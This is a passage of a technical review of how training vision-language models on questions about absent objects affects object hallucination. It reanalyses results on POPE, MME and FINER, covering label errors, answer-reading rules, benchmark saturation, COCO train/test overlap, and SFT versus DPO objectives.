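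Accuracy rose on both kinds of question, which a stricter threshold for answering "yes" can't explain alone. The original models also had little yes-bias on this test. Assuming all their answers were a clear yes or no, mPLUG-Owl said "yes" about 54% of the time and MiniGPT4 about 50%.

MiniGPT4's answers probably weren't all a clear yes or no. Each MME subtask is scored by adding the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions right. A model that always says "yes" therefore gets 50, and random guessing gets about 75. The original MiniGPT4 got 0 on the text translation subtask, most likely because it gave no usable yes-or-no answers. After training it got 77.5, about what guessing would produce. So at least part of its improvement on MME came from learning to answer in the right format.

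The training data also differed from the original models' data in much more than the negatives. MiniGPT4's own instruction data had about 3,500 image descriptions, while LRV-Instruction has 400,000 instructions for 16 tasks. For mPLUG-Owl, Liu and colleagues replaced the LLaVA data, which has about 150,000 examples of three kinds and much longer answers. They attribute the gain on "yes" questions to the greater variety of tasks and the gain on "no" questions to the negatives. The comparison with the original models can't separate the effects of task variety and negatives, although their experiment on the ratio of positives to negatives comes closer.

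The results on GQA, a test with open-ended questions about everyday photographs, suggest that variety and short answers mattered a lot. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 41% to 64%, slightly above the 62% of InstructBLIP-13B, a model nearly twice its size. Most GQA questions are about things that are in the picture, so practice at rejecting absent objects is unlikely to explain the 23-point gain. Accuracy still reached 60% when Liu and colleagues generated the instructions from captions written by another model instead of by people. However, GQA's images come from Visual Genome, so the training and test images share a source.

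On POPE, the trained mPLUG-Owl compares with the original as follows:

| POPE setting | Original accuracy / F1 | Trained accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% / 0.68 | 86% / 0.88 |
| Popular | 57% / 0.66 | 73% / 0.79 |
| Adversarial | 60% / 0.64 | 65% / 0.73 |

These figures have only two digits, so the formula gives ranges. After training on 180,000 negatives, the model confirmed at least 91% of present objects in every setting. But it still wrongly confirmed 22–29% of absent objects in the random setting, 50–55% in the popular setting and 60–70% in the adversarial setting, which uses the absent objects that best fit the scene.

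The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baseline figures look wrong. The original model's accuracy rises as the absent objects get harder, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Its implied recall falls from about 99% to 71%, although it should stay the same because the settings differ only in their absent objects. InstructBLIP's figures are lower than in the paper that introduced POPE, at 63% instead of 74% in the adversarial setting. The training data may also include test images, because POPE uses COCO photographs and Visual Genome took many of its photographs from COCO. The filtering Liu and colleagues describe removed long answers and stray wording, not test images.

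They also tested the trained mPLUG-Owl on HallusionBench. It got 88% of the questions right when the answer was "yes" and 47% when it was "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly better on the "yes" questions (92%) but much worse on the "no" questions (15%). These are two different models, and there is no result for mPLUG-Owl before training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the training.

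### Negatives aimed at a model's own errors

GPT-4 had to predict which absent objects would mislead a vision-language model, and it sometimes predicted poorly, as when it wrote a question about a giraffe for an indoor scene. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) instead took its negative examples from each model's own mistakes.

MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl described 2,000 COCO photographs in detail. GPT-3.5 extracted the objects from each description, and Grounding DINO, an object detector, looked for them in the photograph. Any object the detector couldn't find counted as a hallucination. Templates then turned the results into 79,000 questions and answers for MiniGPT-4 and 58,000 for mPLUG-Owl, covering objects, attributes, positions and relations.

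Only 45% of the 20 objects that MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl most often invented were the same. The objects GPT-4 chose for LRV-Instruction overlapped with MiniGPT-4's top 20 by 40% and with mPLUG-Owl's by 20%. MiniGPT-4 most often invented "cloud" and "sky". A model might well add those to an outdoor scene, but an object detector might also miss a sky that is there, and the training data would then contain false denials. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the data depends on the detector.

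On MME's existence subtask, the original MiniGPT-4 scored 110. Its score rose to 153 with LRV-Instruction and to 175 with the targeted data. The subtask has only 30 images and 60 questions, so these scores correspond to 40, 50 and 55 correct answers. The original mPLUG-Owl scored 88, rising to 118 with LRV-Instruction and 120 with the targeted data, a difference of one question between the two datasets.

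These baselines differ from those of Liu and colleagues, who reported that training raised MiniGPT4's score on the same subtask from 68 to 115 and mPLUG-Owl's from 120 to 165. Absolute scores from different papers are not comparable here, perhaps because the papers used different prompts or ways of reading the answers. Training on LRV-Instruction raised scores in both sets of results, by 30 to 47 points in all four comparisons.

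On POPE, MiniGPT-4's average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 69.7% with LRV-Instruction and to 75.8% with the targeted data. mPLUG-Owl's rose from 58.4% to 65.3% and 67.0%, respectively. Hu and colleagues did not report recall, and calculating it with the formula at first gives a strange result. The original mPLUG-Owl would have confirmed 19% of present objects in the adversarial setting and 35% in the random setting, while rejecting about 90% of absent objects in both. Changing the absent objects should affect the share of absent objects rejected, not the share of present objects confirmed.

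The numbers make sense if F1 is calculated with "no" rather than "yes" as the answer to detect. Recall is then about 90% in all three settings, and the true negative rate rises from 19% to 35% as the absent objects get easier. This reading is almost certainly right, because the same holds for most other models in the comparison. It also fits the paper's scores on AMBER, another hallucination test that calculates F1 this way.

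On that reading, targeted training raised mPLUG-Owl's true negative rate to between 73% and 86%, but its recall dropped from 90% to about 55%. In the adversarial setting, $d'$ rose from 0.42 to 0.69, so the model did become somewhat better at telling present objects from absent ones. The threshold moved much further, with $c$ going from −1.09 to +0.26. A user would now have a model that misses almost half the objects it is asked about, and the average accuracy, up by 8.5 points, gives no hint of this. MiniGPT-4's recall was 70–75% after training on LRV-Instruction and 63% after training on the targeted data. (The original MiniGPT-4's figures don't fit either reading, possibly because it often failed to answer yes or no.)

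AMBER's existence questions can't reveal this kind of loss. The reported accuracy and F1 are consistent only if every question is about an absent object, so a model that always said "no" would score 100%. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on these questions rose from 57% to 62% after training on LRV-Instruction, and to 89% after training on the targeted data.

Hu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison of the two kinds of negatives. They took 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples from LRV-Instruction, then generated the same number of targeted examples from the same images. MiniGPT-4 did better on both POPE and AMBER after training on the targeted set. The images and the amount of data can't explain the difference, but the wording might. The targeted examples used the template "Is there a ... in the image?", which is also how POPE phrases its questions. LRV-Instruction uses many different phrasings,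 so training on it included less of the test format.

The training photographs and POPE's both come from COCO, but another test, VHTest, avoids this overlap by using pictures from an image generator. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on VHTest's existence questions rose from 51% to 61% with LRV-Instruction and to 60% with the targeted data, so targeting made no difference on those questions. It did help on the test as a whole, which also covers other subjects, including colour, counting and reading text. Average accuracy was 44% for the original model, 43% with LRV-Instruction and 54% with the targeted data.

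### Training on altered images

In LRV-Instruction and the targeted data, the picture stays the same and the question introduces the false object. *See Different, Think Better* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) also changes the picture. Its method, ViHallu, starts with a photograph, a caption and a map of the regions that objects occupy. A language model changes one element of the caption, for example from zebras in a field of grass to zebras in a sandy desert. An image generator produces a new picture from the edited caption and the original map, so the layout stays roughly the same.

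A scoring model checked how well each new picture matched its caption, and 5,051 of 7,209 passed. Adding 1,719 original photographs gave a set of 6,770 images with about 50,000 questions and answers. To find useful questions, Dai and colleagues had the model they were about to train describe each image, errors included. If the description mentioned trees that weren't there, the language model writing the questions would tend to produce some about trees. A larger vision-language model, InternVL2.5-38B, supplied the answers, and a vote by three other models removed about 20%. Some questions appear with both the original and the altered picture, with a different answer for each.

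Dai and colleagues trained three models and compared each with its original version on POPE. They reported only accuracy and F1, so the recall and true negative rates in this table were calculated with the formula. The usual reading of F1 is correct this time, because recall barely changes between settings.

| Model and POPE setting | Accuracy | Implied recall | Implied true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
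| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023), random | 87.9% → 90.1% | 83.6% → 84.9% | 92.2% → 95.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 84.4% → 85.0% | 83.5% → 84.9% | 85.4% → 85.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 v2 (2023), random | 82.3% → 85.2% | 93.4% → 88.2% | 71.2% → 82.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 v2, adversarial | 73.1% → 75.8% | 93.3% → 88.1% | 52.8% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024), random | 90.7% → 91.1% | 83.2% → 84.5% | 98.1% → 97.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, adversarial | 87.3% → 86.9% | 83.3% → 84.5% | 91.3% → 89.3% |

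After training, MiniGPT-4 v2 rejected about ten percentage points more of the absent objects but confirmed five points fewer of the present ones. In the adversarial setting, its sensitivity ($d'$) barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.52, while its bias ($c$) rose from −0.72 to −0.42, meaning it was less inclined to answer yes. If the evidence has the same spread for present and absent objects, moving the original model's threshold for answering yes could have raised accuracy to 78%, more than the training achieved. Sensitivity rose noticeably only in the popular setting, from 1.92 to 2.10.

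LLaVA-1.5 improved on both kinds of question in the random setting. In the adversarial setting it gained half a point, all of it from confirming more present objects, and became no better at rejecting absent ones. Dai and colleagues hoped that the unusual scenes in altered images would weaken the model's reliance on objects that often appear together, and they cite the adversarial result as support. But if the training had weakened that reliance, the model should have rejected more absent objects.

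Training made Qwen2-VL answer "yes" more often, the opposite of its effect on MiniGPT-4 v2, so recall rose by about a point and the true negative rate fell by up to two points. In the adversarial setting, this lowered accuracy from 87.27% to 86.93%, a difference of ten questions out of 3,000. Dai and colleagues attribute the drop to minor bias effects and suggest that Qwen2-VL could already handle unusual scenes well. Its average accuracy over the three settings was 89.09% before training and 89.13% after. When Dai and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on four separate parts of the dataset, the F1 scores differed by up to 0.7 points, so changes as small as Qwen2-VL's could easily be due to chance.

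The altered images may not have caused the gains. The training answers came from a much larger model, and learning from them could help even with ordinary photographs. The main experiments vary the number of images and the choice of subset, but don't include training on unaltered photographs alone. Qwen2-VL also improved from 69.6 to 84.0 on LLaVA-Bench, a small test of conversation, description and reasoning that does not focus on hallucination. A gain that broad could come from the detailed answers as easily as from the altered images.

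The dataset's description doesn't name the source of the 1,719 original photographs, so some may overlap with POPE's COCO images. But POPE's photographs are real, so learning to spot generated pictures wouldn't help a model on the test.

### Absent objects in the training data of released models

Developers asked models about absent objects before LRV-Instruction. *PaLI* (2022) describes a Google model whose pretraining tasks included answering whether a named object was in the image and finding objects from a list that included some not in the image. An automatic system produced the object labels used for the yes-or-no questions. These labels were incomplete, so an unlabeled object could still be in the image.

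PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter open model that Google released in 2024, had similar training. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) list "Is {thing} in the image?" among the question templates, along with one that asks which of several named things are present. They don't give the share of "no" answers. They removed near-duplicates of their test images from the pretraining data, a precaution that the descriptions of LRV-Instruction, the targeted data and ViHallu don't mention.

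*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data for Molmo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Paid annotators marked objects in images with points so that the model could learn to answer requests by pointing. The pointing data also includes 359,000 requests for things that were not in the image, about 15% of the total. Pointing data made up 28.8% of the fine-tuning mix, so if the developers sampled it evenly, roughly 4% of all fine-tuning examples were requests for something absent.

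Molmo's pointing test doesn't show how well training on absent objects worked. Some of its 493 questions are about absent objects. For these, precision and recall both count as 1 if the model correctly responds that the object isn't in the image, and 0 otherwise. Molmo-72B scored 75.8% for precision and 75.4% for recall. These averages combine correct rejections with correct points, so a model could raise its recall by rejecting more absent objects without finding any more of the present ones. Deitke and colleagues compared many versions of the training data, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of including absent objects.

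The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes models from Alibaba with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The developers added non-existent object categories to the queries in their detection data, which trains models to locate named objects. They don't report how many such queries they added, what the target answers were, or how models trained without them compare. They also used PixMo's public pointing data, but don't say whether they included its requests for absent objects.

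Similar negatives now appear in datasets for more specific tasks. *Ground-V* (2025) trains models to exactly outline an object the user describes, and includes requests for objects that aren't in the image. Given the image and a list of its contents, a model generates the absent objects. The examples in its prompt range from very easy to fairly hard: a laptop for a picture of an airplane on a runway, a television for a table with a laptop and cups, and a businesswoman for a picture of a businessman. The training method in *FINER* (2026) targets questions that are wrong only in a fine detail.

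These releases change what a before-and-after comparison measures. The original MiniGPT4 was instruction-tuned only on image descriptions, so LRV-Instruction added a new kind of question to its training. Qwen2.5-VL has already been trained on absent objects, at least in detection. An experiment that starts from Qwen2.5-VL therefore measures the effect of additional negatives, and a small gain would not mean that the earlier ones had no effect.

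## Audits of the yes-or-no tests

A gain of one percentage point on one setting of POPE means 30 more correct answers out of 3,000. Whether that could be luck depends on how many answers changed. Suppose training corrects 115 wrong answers and makes 85 correct ones wrong. If training had no real effect, chance would produce a net change of 30 or more, in either direction, about 3% of the time. If it corrects 215 and makes 185 wrong, the gain is the same, but chance would produce a change that large about 13% of the time. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) recommends reporting how many correct answers a method makes wrong, which would make this calculation possible.

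Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the questions as independent although there are six about each image. Averaging over the three settings helps less than it seems to, because all three use the same 1,500 questions about present objects.

Scores also vary slightly between repeated runs. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports spreads of about 0.1 to 0.5 points in accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL on one version of POPE. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), three kinds of preference training lowered F1 on the adversarial setting from 84.18 to between 83.87 and 83.91. The paper warns against ranking the methods on differences that small.

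Besides the problem of chance, POPE's labels contain errors, and the same model can get quite different scores depending on how researchers run it and read its answers.

### Errors in the labels

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck COCO's labels for all 500 POPE images and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
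| "Yes" (the same questions in every setting) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from look-alikes. COCO's annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels came from objects the annotators had overlooked, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Wrong "no" labels are rarest in the random setting, where the object in question is least likely to be in the picture.

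Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions, and scored 17 open models on the original and corrected versions. The table shows five of these models, with F1 averaged over the three settings.

| Model | F1, original labels (rank) | F1, corrected labels (rank) | Yes-rate, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) | 46.0% |
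| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 (4th) | 91.1 (12th) | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) | 41.2% |

On the original labels, only 1.4 points separate the first model from the twelfth, and correcting the labels was enough to reverse their order.

The original labels favour models that readily answer "yes". Since 9.3% of the "yes" labels are wrong, a model that made no mistakes could confirm at most 90.7% of the objects POPE lists as present. InternVL2.5-26B confirmed 93.5%, so it must have agreed with some of the wrong labels. In the random setting, its false alarms rose from 60 to 111 after the correction, because some "yes" answers that had counted as correct now counted as false alarms. InternVL2.5-78B is more cautious, and its average recall rose from 83.1% to 93.4%.

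F1 on the corrected labels still depends heavily on a model's threshold for saying "yes". In the adversarial setting, the 26B model scores 87.7 and the 78B model 93.1, yet $d'$ calculated from their counts is about 3.1 for both. Their F1 scores differ because the 26B model has a lower threshold.

These errors matter because training on negative instances often makes a model more cautious, and some of the recall it then loses on POPE may come from correctly answering "no".

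While building a harder test, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) did a second recheck in *DASH*, limited to questions where a model had answered "yes" but the label was "no". PaliGemma (2024) had done this on 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about supposedly absent objects. The object was in the picture in 35 of those cases (25.5%), and another 31 (22.6%) were ambiguous, which leaves 71 clear hallucinations, about half the original count.

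The 25.5% is far above the 1.7% of all "no" labels that Neuhaus and Hein found to be wrong, because an accurate model disagrees with the key mostly where the key is mistaken. The better the model, the larger the share of its recorded hallucinations that are really label errors. (The two rechecks share two authors, so they are not fully independent.)

### Reading "yes" or "no" from the output

A test also needs a rule for turning the model's output into an answer. One common-sense rule compares the output layer's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) showed in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* how this can go wrong with LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023).

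The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes" and "yes", each with and without a leading space. LLaVA-1.5's prompt ends where the next word needs a leading space, so the model answered all 9,000 POPE questions with the capitalised, spaced version of "Yes" or "No". The faulty rule compares the lower-case versions without a space, which the model never produced.

Jayakumar and Thilak applied this rule and a correct one to the same outputs. The correct rule takes the highest score among four spellings of "yes" and compares it with the highest among four spellings of "no". These are the results on the adversarial setting, with accuracy and the true negative rate calculated from their counts:

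| | Tokens the model never produces | Tokens it does produce |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.761 | 0.822 |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 83.1% |
| Object recall | 95.9% | 78.3% |
| True negative rate | 43.9% | 87.9% |
| Yes-rate | 0.760 | 0.452 |

The model answered "No" 1,644 times, and the faulty rule counted 924 of those answers as "yes". The object was absent in 660 of these cases, so the rule counted correct rejections as hallucinations. It was present in the other 264, so the rule counted misses as hits. The rule never turned a "Yes" into a "no". A researcher using it would see a severe yes-bias in a model that actually answers "yes" slightly too rarely, and might then train the model on negative instances to correct it.

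Jayakumar and Thilak applied the eight LLaVA-1.5 token numbers to Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, whose vocabularies are numbered differently, and got an F1 of 0. When they looked up the right tokens for each model, F1 was between 0.80 and 0.92 for all five models they tested. Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" usually gave the same result, but it failed for InstructBLIP because the text their program extracted did not begin with the answer. The resulting score was what a model would get by always saying "yes".

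Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that report improvements to LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial setting. Five report gains smaller than the 6.1 points that the reading rule alone can produce, and none states which rule it used. The six papers' baselines for the same unmodified model range from 73.5 to 82.1. Jayakumar and Thilak say they cannot tell which published results, if any, are affected. They ran the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, so their scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

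### One model, three measurements

Similar accuracy figures can also hide large disagreements. Three papers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, without any modification, on POPE's popular setting with COCO images:

| Paper | Accuracy | Object recall | True negative rate | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CAST* | 86.2% | 90.7% | 81.7% | 54.5% |
| Jayakumar and Thilak | 86.0% | 79.4% | 92.5% | 43.4% |
| Yin and colleagues | 85.8% | 76.2% | 95.4% | 40.4% |

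The recall and true negative rate for Yin and colleagues follow from their accuracy and yes-rate. Accuracy differs by less than half a point, but recall differs by more than 14 points. Many of the training effects in the previous section are smaller than this difference in recall. The prompt, numerical precision, decoding method and rule for reading answers could all contribute to it.

Changing the prompt alone can raise accuracy by shifting the model's threshold for answering "yes". Yin and colleagues added "Answer Yes if possible" to each question, which adds no visual information. On the random setting, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.2%. By the formulas above, $d'$ hardly changed, from 2.74 to 2.67, while the criterion $c$ fell from 0.68 to 0.26. With the original prompt, the model had answered "yes" to only 38.7% of the questions, so making it more willing to say "yes"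 helped. On the adversarial setting, the same instruction raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The decoding method also affects accuracy. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%, it always answers "No" with greedy decoding but answers "Yes" 8.8% of the time with sampling. Yin and colleagues excluded tokens much less likely than the top one before sampling, which makes the results close to those of greedy decoding. This raised the accuracy of three models on GQA images by 1.2 to 1.6 points. A paper that compares a sampled baseline with a new method that uses greedy decoding could report such a gain as reduced hallucination.

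### Saturation

Newer models have little room left to improve on POPE, although their scores are well below 100%. A model that answered every clear question correctly and matched the original key on half of the ambiguous ones would score about 90%. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) reports POPE accuracies of 88.84% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 89.11% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Qwen3-VL-2B averages 89.6% in *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), so a sixteenfold difference in size barely changes the score. Hallucination is still far from solved, since the 8B and 32B models both get only 58.14% on a set of harder questions in *PVFH-Bench*.

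A method for reducing hallucination may therefore appear useless on a new model because the test can't register an improvement. *SAVAA* (2026) compares four such methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. In the random setting, the unmodified model scores 93.24%, and none of the four methods scores higher.

Correcting the labels doesn't fix saturation. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models confirm more than 90% of present objects and reject more than 90% of absent ones. Models have more room to improve in the adversarial setting, where the best F1 on corrected labels is 93.1, than in the random setting, where it is 95.9. Older models such as MiniGPT-4 also have plenty of room to improve, so saturation is less of a problem for the early training experiments than for recent ones.

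POPE also seems to require little visual detail. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model, and accuracy fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The image encoder had already mixed information between tokens, so the remaining ones may have kept some of the deleted tokens' information. Still, a training method could improve a model's ability to detect small or half-hidden objects without changing its POPE score much.

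### COCO in training and testing

POPE's original images come from COCO's 2014 validation set. When COCO's maintainers redrew the split in 2017, they moved most of those validation images into the training set. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) notes that developers widely use the 2017 training images for pretraining and instruction tuning. Many models were therefore probably trained on POPE's test images, though not necessarily with the same questions.

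The larger version of POPE has 27,000 questions on images from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, but the overlap between these collections limits its variety. A-OKVQA takes its pictures from COCO, and GQA shares some with COCO through Visual Genome. Li and colleagues labelled the objects in A-OKVQA and GQA with an automatic segmentation model, and Neuhaus and Hein's recheck does not cover either collection.

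Some training sets resemble the test even more closely. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on about 160,000 yes-or-no pairs built from COCO images and testing on POPE's popular setting. Each image had two "yes" and two "no" questions about the same COCO categories that POPE uses. Besides anything it learns about absent objects, a model trained this way could learn the test's balance of answers and its annotators' habits, such as calling a mouse and keyboard a laptop. When the training instead used descriptions of particular objects in COCO images, ordinary fine-tuning lowered POPE accuracy below the base model's.

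### Which results survive

Comparisons within one paper are the most reliable if the prompt, decoding, numerical precision and rule for reading answers are the same before and after training, because an error that affects both scores equally then cancels out. Label errors don't cancel completely, because they penalise the model that answers "yes" less often. For instance, a version of InternVL2.5-26B with further preference training answers "yes" more often than the original. Its average F1 is 1.3 points lower than the original's on the old labels and 3.1 points lower on the corrected ones.

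Wrong or ambiguous labels also cannot fully explain large changes. Hu and colleagues' targeted negatives appear to have lowered mPLUG-Owl's recall from 90% to about 55%. Even if the model had changed its answer on all of the 23% of "yes" questions with wrong or ambiguous labels, at least 12 points of the drop would involve clearly visible objects. MiniGPT-4 v2's five-point loss of recall after training on altered images is less certain, because it amounts to about 78 questions and POPE has roughly 350 wrong or ambiguous "yes" labels. In the same experiment, LLaVA-1.5's half-point gain in the adversarial setting is too small to interpret.

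Results on corrected labels deserve more weight, and some researchers now use them. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026), for example, uses them for the COCO part of POPE. Accuracy on this part slightly favors models that lean toward "no", because only 42% to 44% of the remaining questions have "yes" as the answer. This imbalance doesn't affect recall or the true negative rate. The corrected version keeps the original images and questions, so anyone who saved a model's individual answers can rescore them without running the model again.

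## Experiments that vary the share of negatives and the training objective

Most of the training results so far compare a model before and after it learns from a whole new dataset, so they can't isolate the effect of the negatives. More controlled experiments keep the source of the examples fixed and vary either the share of negatives or the training objective.

### Five mixes of positives and negatives

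Liu and colleagues trained a model on five mixes of LRV-Instruction, from all positive to all negative. They then had it answer "Yes" or "No" on their evaluation set of 1,000 hand-checked examples from the same dataset. The model was one of their two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but they don't say which in the results. The values of $d'$ (sensitivity) and $c$ (criterion) below are calculated from the accuracies, assuming that "yes" is right for every positive item and "no" for every negative one.

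| Positives : negatives in training | Accuracy on positives | Accuracy on negatives | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 97% | 5% | 0.24 | −1.76 |
| 2:1 | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| 1:1 | 92% | 85% | 2.44 | −0.18 |
| 1:2 | 87% | 86% | 2.21 | −0.02 |
| All negative | 10% | 98% | 0.77 | 1.67 |

The all-positive mix draws on the same varied dataset, but the model trained on it still accepted 95% of the false instructions, so variety alone evidently isn't enough to make a model reject them. The model trained only on negatives rejected nearly every false instruction, but its recall was very low because it also rejected nine out of ten true ones. It would still score very well on a test that asks only about absent objects.

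The 1:1 mix has the highest average score, 88.5%, compared with 86.5% for 1:2 and 72.5% for 2:1. Liu and colleagues prefer it and describe it as the best on both positives and negatives, although it has the highest score on neither. The case against 2:1 is strong, but the case against 1:2 is weaker because the difference in $d'$ is small enough to be chance on a test of this size. The 1:2 mix clearly makes the model more cautious, lowering its score by five points on positives and raising it by one on negatives.

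A change in the prior explains only part of this pattern. If the 2:1 model had the same sensitivity as the 1:1 model and differed only in its threshold, doubling the odds of "yes" in training should give 95% on positives and 77% on negatives. The 2:1 model got 95% on positives but only 50% on negatives. A larger share of negatives therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to tell true instructions from false ones, up to a point.

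The training and evaluation examples come from the same source, which probably inflates the scores of the better mixes. GPT-4 may also have worded the negatives differently from the positives, and a model could learn to recognise that wording without using the image.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RSHallu*, tested the ratio of misleading to ordinary questions again, using Qwen2-VL (2024) on satellite and aerial images. They suspected that equal shares might not be best, because ordinary questions probably outnumber misleading ones in real use. They kept the training set the same size and tried four mixes, in which misleading questions made up 47% to 60% of the total. With equal shares, 77.3% of answers were free of hallucination, compared with 76.0% to 76.4% for the other mixes and 70.4% before training. The differences between the mixes are small enough that, on 2,023 questions,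 they could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the exact ratio matters little, but they didn't try anything as unbalanced as 2:1, where LRV-Instruction's results got much worse.

Some researchers use more positives than negatives to protect recall. Augustin and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned PaliGemma using, for each object, 400 images that contained it and 200 that didn't.

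A similar trade-off appears in text-only models that learn to decline questions. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes training a model on 20,000 questions, some paired with their real answers and others with "I don't know." As the share of real answers rose, the model gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.

### What SFT and DPO do with a negative instance

LRV-Instruction's negatives work through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which needs only a correct answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a pair. For the kitchen without a refrigerator, the question might be "Can you see a stove, a refrigerator and a kettle in this image?" The pair could then be:

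- **Accepted answer, $a^+$:** "No, but I can see a stove, a sink and a kettle in this image."
- **Rejected answer, $a^-$:** "Yes, I can see a stove, a refrigerator and a kettle in this image."

With image $x$, question $q$ and trained model $\pi_\theta$, SFT minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x, q)$$

The rejected answer doesn't appear in this formula. "Yes" becomes less likely only because "No" becomes more likely and the probabilities of all first tokens must add to 1. SFT also trains the model on every other token of the accepted answer, including "I can see" and "in this image".

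DPO compares the two answers, and compares the trained model with a frozen copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x,q)}{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid x,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid x,q)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ sets how far the two models must differ before the loss becomes small. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) draws the same contrast for text-only models between SFT, which raises the probability of one specified alternative, and DPO, which raises that probability relative to the probability of the original answer.

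Suppose the frozen copy gives the false "Yes" answer 7.4 times the probability of the correct one, so its log ratio is −2. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training reverses the preference, so that the correct answer is 7.4 times as likely, the bracket is 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is still 0.51. It falls to 0.05 only when the bracket is about 30, which means the odds in favour of the correct answer have grown by a factor of about ten trillion. DPO therefore keeps increasing these odds long after the model has started to favour the correct answer.

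### One false detail among true ones

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim et al., CVPR 2026) gives the fullest comparison of SFT and DPO on negative instances. It first shows that a false detail is harder to catch when the rest of the question is true. InternVL-3.5-14B (2025) correctly answered "No" about 80% of the time when the question named a single wrong object, such as a wolf in a picture of a cat. When the question described the cat's coat, head and ears correctly but put the cat below the chair instead of on it, accuracy dropped to about 20%.

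Xiao and colleagues built two tests around such questions. FINER-CompreCap uses 560 COCO images for which people had listed the objects, attributes and relations. FINER-DOCCI uses 5,000 images from another collection, with lists that a language model extracted from long human-written captions. Both tests have four kinds of question. Three ask whether the image contains a combination of objects, attributes or relations, with up to six items in one question. The fourth is a "what" question that may contain a false attribute, such as "What is the dog with yellow fur standing under?" when the dog's fur is brown.

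For each true item, a language model proposed four replacements meant to be false. Some were also true, such as "ground" as a replacement for "wall" in a photo that showed both. To find these, a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model tried to pick the original item out of the five. If it confidently chose a replacement, the language model wrote a new one.

Each question comes in a true and a false version, with five possible answers. For the first three kinds of question, one answer begins with "Yes" and the other four with "No, but I can see", each followed by a different description. A model must therefore identify what is actually in the picture as well as reject the false item. The score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly:

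$$\text{Acc}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{true version } i \text{ correct}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{false version } i \text{ correct}]$$

Always choosing "Yes" or always choosing "No" gives a score of 0. Picking one of the five answers at random gives $1/5 \times 1/5 = 4\%$. Choosing "Yes" or "No" at random, then picking at random among the "No" answers if needed, gives 6.25%. People scored between 90% and 97.5%, though on only 20 questions from each part of the tests.

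Paired scoring rules out those extreme strategies, but moving the threshold can still raise the score. In a simplified test with only "yes" and "no" as answers, a model that accepts 98% of true versions and rejects 50% of false ones gets both right in 49% of pairs, if its errors are independent. With a stricter threshold and the same $d'$, it could accept 90% and reject 78%, raising its paired accuracy to 70%.

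### Training on PixMo captions

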